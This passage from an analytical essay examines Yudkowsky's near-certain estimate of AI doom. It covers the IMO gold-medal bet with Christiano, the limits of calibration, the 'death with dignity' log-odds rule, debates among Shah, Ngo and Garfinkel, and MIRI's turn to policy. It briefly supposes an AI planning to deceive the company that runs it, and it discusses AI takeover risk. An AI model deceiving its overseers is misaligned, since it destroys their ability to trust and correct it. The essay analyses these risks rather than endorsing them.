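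| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2.00 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 1.10 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Both men thought an AI gold medal unlikely, so people would have learned little from a failure. A success would double the odds that Yudkowsky was the better guide, if it were the only evidence and each man's forecast fully reflected his understanding of AI.

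Christiano added more detailed rules before the 2025 contest, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold. The AI had to solve enough problems without partial credit, and it had four and a half hours for each day's problems. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. If a company graded its own entry, he would accept any result that looked defensible.

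In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). Luong and Lockhart announced DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), after the Olympiad's own graders had checked the answers. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its entry. Christiano confirmed that the bet had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

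Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was by far the hardest. Christiano had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years, and Yudkowsky had given no probability for that. This doesn't affect who won the bet, which was about the medal.

Christiano had warned in May 2022 that the result would be "mostly noise", though "not nothing". The bet tested his intuition about theorem-proving, a field he had never worked in, and he and Yudkowsky liked similar methods for proving theorems. It was not a good test of whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden. In his original post, Christiano had suggested that observers who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, and Christiano withdrew the suggestion because neither man had thought about the question very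 carefully.

Luck also played a part, because the 2025 Olympiad had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Epoch AI judged the five no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, and thought the main advance was in reliability.

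Suppose a reader averages Yudkowsky's 99.5% with Christiano's 20%, treating them as estimates of the same event. With equal weights, the average is just under 60%. Multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 raises the average to about 61%, and doubling his weight raises it to 73%, which is still far from near-certainty. The bet was also about how soon AI would be good at mathematics, not whether it would kill people. Christiano did say in advance that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt leap in AI's power, from 30% to 50%, which would move him towards Yudkowsky on one of the premises behind doom.

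### Which way humility points

Yudkowsky had already answered people who simply told him to be humbler. In December 2021 he published a long dialogue criticising attempts to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. In it, an imaginary character called Humbali accuses him of being absolutely certain of his whole way of reasoning, and thinks a humbler person would expect AGI later. Yudkowsky replies that doubt alone is no reason to move an estimate later rather than earlier. If someone loses confidence in a forecast of 2040, the forecast could be too early or too late.

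He is right that humility is no reason to prefer earlier or later dates. But it is a reason to lower a 99.5% estimate of doom because, as with the rocket analogy, allowing for a mistaken model can hardly raise the estimate and could lower it a lot. The size of the drop depends on the alternative model. If that model is given 10% weight and puts doom at 50%, the estimate falls to about 94.6%. If it puts doom at 95%, the estimate falls only to 99.05%.

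A critic who wants Yudkowsky to lower his confidence much further has to describe a more hopeful model and explain why it deserves substantial weight, as Christiano tried to do in his list of disagreements. Garfinkel's cases are a reason to assign more probability to such a model, because Yudkowsky was also confident in the models behind his earlier forecasts, but they don't supply one.

### What calibration can show about extinction

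Even an excellent forecasting record would be weak support for a figure like 99.5%. A forecaster whose 99.5% forecasts come true only 95% of the time would still get twenty in a row right about 36% of the time, so a short run of successes proves little. Ruling out a true success rate below 99.5%, at the 95% confidence level that scientists commonly use, would take about 600 correct forecasts in a row. Those forecasts would also have to be about similar questions, and no one has made 600 forecasts about technologies that might end the world.

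Commenters disagreed about whether success on easier questions would carry over to harder ones. Jotto999 argued that people who are well calibrated on three-year questions about AI have a better chance on thirty-year ones than people who are not, even if both groups do poorly. MondSemmel replied that forecasters are generally worse at long-range questions and at probabilities below 1% or above 99%. That is a reason not to use ordinary forecasters to dismiss Yudkowsky, but it is equally a reason to doubt his extreme figure. Bensinger guessed that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks from each of the leading figures would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust. He thought most of the evidence had to come from the quality of their arguments and how well these fit what people already know.

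Predictions of extinction also leave a lopsided record, because people can look back only on the ones that failed. It would be unfair to mark Yudkowsky down for the nanotechnology forecast just because everyone survived. But he had also predicted that the technology would exist by 2010. People could have lived to see that part come true, but the technology did not arrive.

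## What the estimate was for, and whether its exact value matters

Yudkowsky wanted people to act on his estimate, however discouraging they found it. In the April post, an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and proposes to act as if it will work, despite good arguments that it won't. The questioner reasons that if the arguments are right, everyone will die anyway, so only the cases where the scheme works are worth planning for. Yudkowsky replies that this means moving into an imaginary world because it is easier to save.

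Yudkowsky allowed that an expected-value argument might justify risking everything on one improbable assumption. But he wrote that people don't stop at one, because they keep meeting unpleasant facts and assuming them away. If someone makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. That person is planning for about one possible world in 400 and neglecting the rest.

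Yudkowsky also thought that in the worlds where humanity survives, people stay realistic and keep improving their poor chances until something turns out easier than expected, and by then they have the resources and good sense to use it. He thought such lucky breaks did happen, but that a person who counted on a particular one would probably be disappointed. Desperate schemes would also take money and effort away from people preparing for whatever break might come.

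Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to ethics. He argued that lying or doing something extreme to prevent the end of the world would not save anyone in practice, even though someone who expects that end may feel entitled to try. If good people lied about how much hope there was, others would have no reason to trust them when a real opportunity appeared.

### Dignity points as a guide to action

Yudkowsky meant dignity points to keep people trying when nothing they did seemed to improve a tiny chance of survival. One of his examples was Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, this work would let someone warn a company's managers that their AI might be planning to deceive them, and the managers would go ahead anyway. He still considered this better than no warning, and thought such efforts would leave humanity better able to use a lucky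 break.

Small gains can also add up, which is hard to see in percentages. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds. The first raises the chance to 0.2%, while the tenth raises it from 34% to 51%. The tenth adds far more percentage points, but each project multiplies the odds by the same factor, and they could have come in any order. Yudkowsky expected only a handful of such projects, along with more bad news.

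*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short explanation of the post, presents this as a choice between changing one's beliefs and changing one's goal. If people talk themselves into hope, the error will spread to their other beliefs. They can keep an accurate view of the world by aiming to raise the log odds of survival rather than to survive. The explanation acknowledges that a substitute goal can also lead to the wrong action, but Yudkowsky considered that the smaller risk.

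Christiano accepted this part of Yudkowsky's case. His list of agreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* includes the warning against assuming there is hope. He wrote that even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone who bets on a particular reason for that will probably pick the wrong one. He advised anyone who thinks humanity looks doomed to maximize the log odds of success, as a robust way to benefit from lucky breaks. Christiano's estimate of the danger was far lower than Yudkowsky's, so people can take this advice without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

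### When counting in bits misleads

For any single estimate, whatever raises the probability of survival also raises its log odds, so the two measures rank projects in the same order. The rankings can differ when someone is unsure how hard alignment is and averages each measure over the possibilities.

In an invented example, someone thinks humanity is equally likely to be in a hard world, where it has a 0.01% chance of survival, or an easy one, where it has a 50% chance. They can fund either a project that helps only in the hard world or one that helps only in the easy world, but not both.

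| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the hard world | Rises from 0.01% to 1% | Stays at 0.01% |
| Survival in the easy world | Stays at 50% | Rises from 50% to 60% |
| Average probability gained | 0.5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average bits gained | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bits gained on the overall chance of survival | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Project B adds ten times as much probability, but Project A adds far more bits on average. The last row removes this conflict by averaging the probabilities first and then converting the result to log odds. Project A raises the overall chance of survival from 25.0% to 25.5%, while Project B raises it to 30.0%, so B is better on both measures. A person who wants humanity to survive should therefore choose B, and should not average bits across worlds.

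A commenter on the April post had noticed the same problem. If the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, it averages 0.55%, which is better than a fixed 0.5%, but averaging the log odds makes it look worse. The commenter pointed out that people who averaged log odds might even avoid learning how good their chances were.

Yudkowsky answered that in the long term people should maximize the probability of survival. He meant log odds as a short-term guide while that probability is tiny and people expect more opportunities to improve it. He compared this to a gambler who refuses a bet with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of losing everything, because they expect to bet again. On this reading, his rule does not favour Project A.

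The choice depends on how likely the hard world is. Project A adds more to the chance of survival than Project B only if the hard world is more than about 91% likely. In this example, someone who puts the overall chance of doom at 95% should narrowly prefer B, while at Yudkowsky's 99.5%, A adds ten times as much as B. Two very pessimistic estimates can therefore lead to different choices. It matters much less whether the chance of survival in the hard world starts at 0.01% or 0.001%, since Project A adds about one percentage point there either way.

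### Shah and Ngo on priorities

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo argued about how much the number matters in practice. Ngo thought that deferring to Yudkowsky on large questions was mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and that his exact probabilities mattered less. Garfinkel replied that people already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

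Shah thought Ngo's view suited researchers better than people who had to decide where to spend money. He gave the example of a funder choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics that could cause human extinction. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction by other means makes a lasting difference in only one world in 10,000, so the work loses a factor of 10,000 in value. At Shah's own estimate of under 50%, it loses a factor of less than two. By the same calculation, the factor is 20 at 95% and 200 at 99.5%. (This counts only humanity's long-term survival, and preventing a pandemic would also save people in the meantime.)

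Ngo objected that Shah was using Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger without his other beliefs. Yudkowsky also thought that more money would do very little for AI safety, so a funder who adopted his estimate should adopt that belief too.

This objection can remove most of the factor of 10,000 from the comparison. Suppose one project doubles the odds of surviving AI, and another raises the chance of surviving everything else from 98% to 99%. If AI doom has a 50% chance, the AI project adds about 33 times as much to humanity's overall chance of survival as the other project. If AI doom has a 99.99% chance, it adds about 98 times as much. The AI project's advantage only triples, because near-certain doom shrinks the benefits of both projects. If the AI project instead added one percentage point to the chance of surviving AI at both levels of risk, its advantage would grow by a factor of 5,000.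 So the funder's choice depends heavily on how much AI safety work can achieve, which the probability of doom does not settle. But the exact figure matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to fund either project or help people alive now.

Ngo preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give weight to the policies that followed from his whole worldview. He thought few people had worldviews coherent enough to be worth following like this. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the claims behind his research and Ngo is 10% confident. The research is nine times as valuable if one defers entirely to Yudkowsky rather than to Ngo. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then giving it 30% of the weight, produces an average of about 20%, only twice Ngo's own figure.

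Shah called this a crazy way to compare the value of projects, because it seemed to imply that no project could be more than about ten times better than another if a critic gave its supporters a 10% chance of being right. Ngo replied that projects could differ by much more than that within one person's worldview. He wanted funders to work out what each worldview recommended and divide their resources among the recommendations, instead of averaging all the probabilities.

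Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer and that most of his calculations no longer applied to it. He still thought the weights mattered, since cutting one person's weight from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of the resources. Ngo thought such a change would make little difference to alignment funding, because nobody knew how to use more money. Shah answered that it would also affect which research newcomers learned about and which policies people lobbied for. Ngo later wrote up his theory in more detail but did not expect it to settle the argument.

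Ngo's method works best for a large funder, who can support several approaches at once. People choosing a career have less room to divide their effort. Even for the funder, Ngo's method mainly shifts the problem from assessing Yudkowsky's probability of doom to deciding how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve, which still depends on his reasoning and record.

### The costs of too much pessimism

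In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel feared that an exaggerated estimate of doom would leave people anxious and alienated and make them neglect other dangers, including other threats from AI. He also worried that it would make the people warning about AI seem irrational, cultish or even threatening, so they would struggle to recruit or keep people for important work. He was most concerned about newcomers, who were more likely to defer to a famous figure and less likely to know how much experts disagreed.

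Readers of the April post reported some of these effects. One wrote that it had brought them to tears. Another said their brother had decided not to worry about AI because he considered Yudkowsky an alarmist and his community cult-like. Shah had heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". But other readers said the post had persuaded them to start working on alignment, because they realized they couldn't leave it to the experts. These anecdotes show that the post had both effects, but not which was more common.

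One commenter on the April post complained about the confusion it had caused. Rob Bensinger replied that people shouldn't hold alarming estimates to a higher standard than reassuring ones. Both are claims about the world, he wrote, and people should examine them equally closely. The commenter answered that he wasn't asking for a higher standard, but wanted Yudkowsky to explain why he had become so pessimistic.

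When Garfinkel's post appeared, Bensinger agreed that widespread belief in imminent doom could do serious harm if it was mistaken, but he didn't think it was. He thought the benefits of discussing it openly far outweighed the drawbacks, though he conceded that "Death With Dignity" had been a poor way to introduce some people to the idea. Bensinger is right that distress is no evidence against an estimate, but Garfinkel had not claimed that it was. The harms are a reason to check a frightening number carefully before spreading it.

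Some of the distress came from the words Yudkowsky chose. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the aim of maximizing log odds but found the name "dying with dignity" depressing. People usually use that phrase for terminally ill patients who accept death, whereas Yudkowsky was urging people to keep fighting. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage, so it is better to work out which cards could still win the game, the "outs", and prepare to use one if it turns up.

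Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more hopeful attitude. He acknowledged that it might tempt people to bet on unlikely but comforting scenarios. A Magic player knows what is in the deck and can sensibly plan around one unlikely card, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. Ladish answered that people with no real outs should spend their time looking for some. He also thought they could work on something that any successful plan would need, even if they doubted that the other parts would be ready in time. Unlike the imaginary questioner in Yudkowsky's post, they would not have to believe that their own scheme would work.

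### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI was already looking for a new plan before the April post. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If they would not agree yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

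Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking attendees, including Bourgon, for their probability of doom.

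MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. This reasoning follows the log-odds rule, which MIRI could apply without deciding whether the chance of survival was 0.1% or 5%, because it only had to judge which plan would improve that chance the most. One staff member disagreed and thought MIRI could contribute more through research, including technical work that would help regulators.

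The new strategy also differed from what Yudkowsky had expected in 2022. In the April post, he wrote that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger, and that if the leading companies held back, another would destroy the world about a year later. When a commenter suggested coordinating to halt the supply of computer chips, he asked what chance the world would have even with three or six more years. By 2024, MIRI itself was seeking a halt, and Bourgon wrote that the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year earlier.
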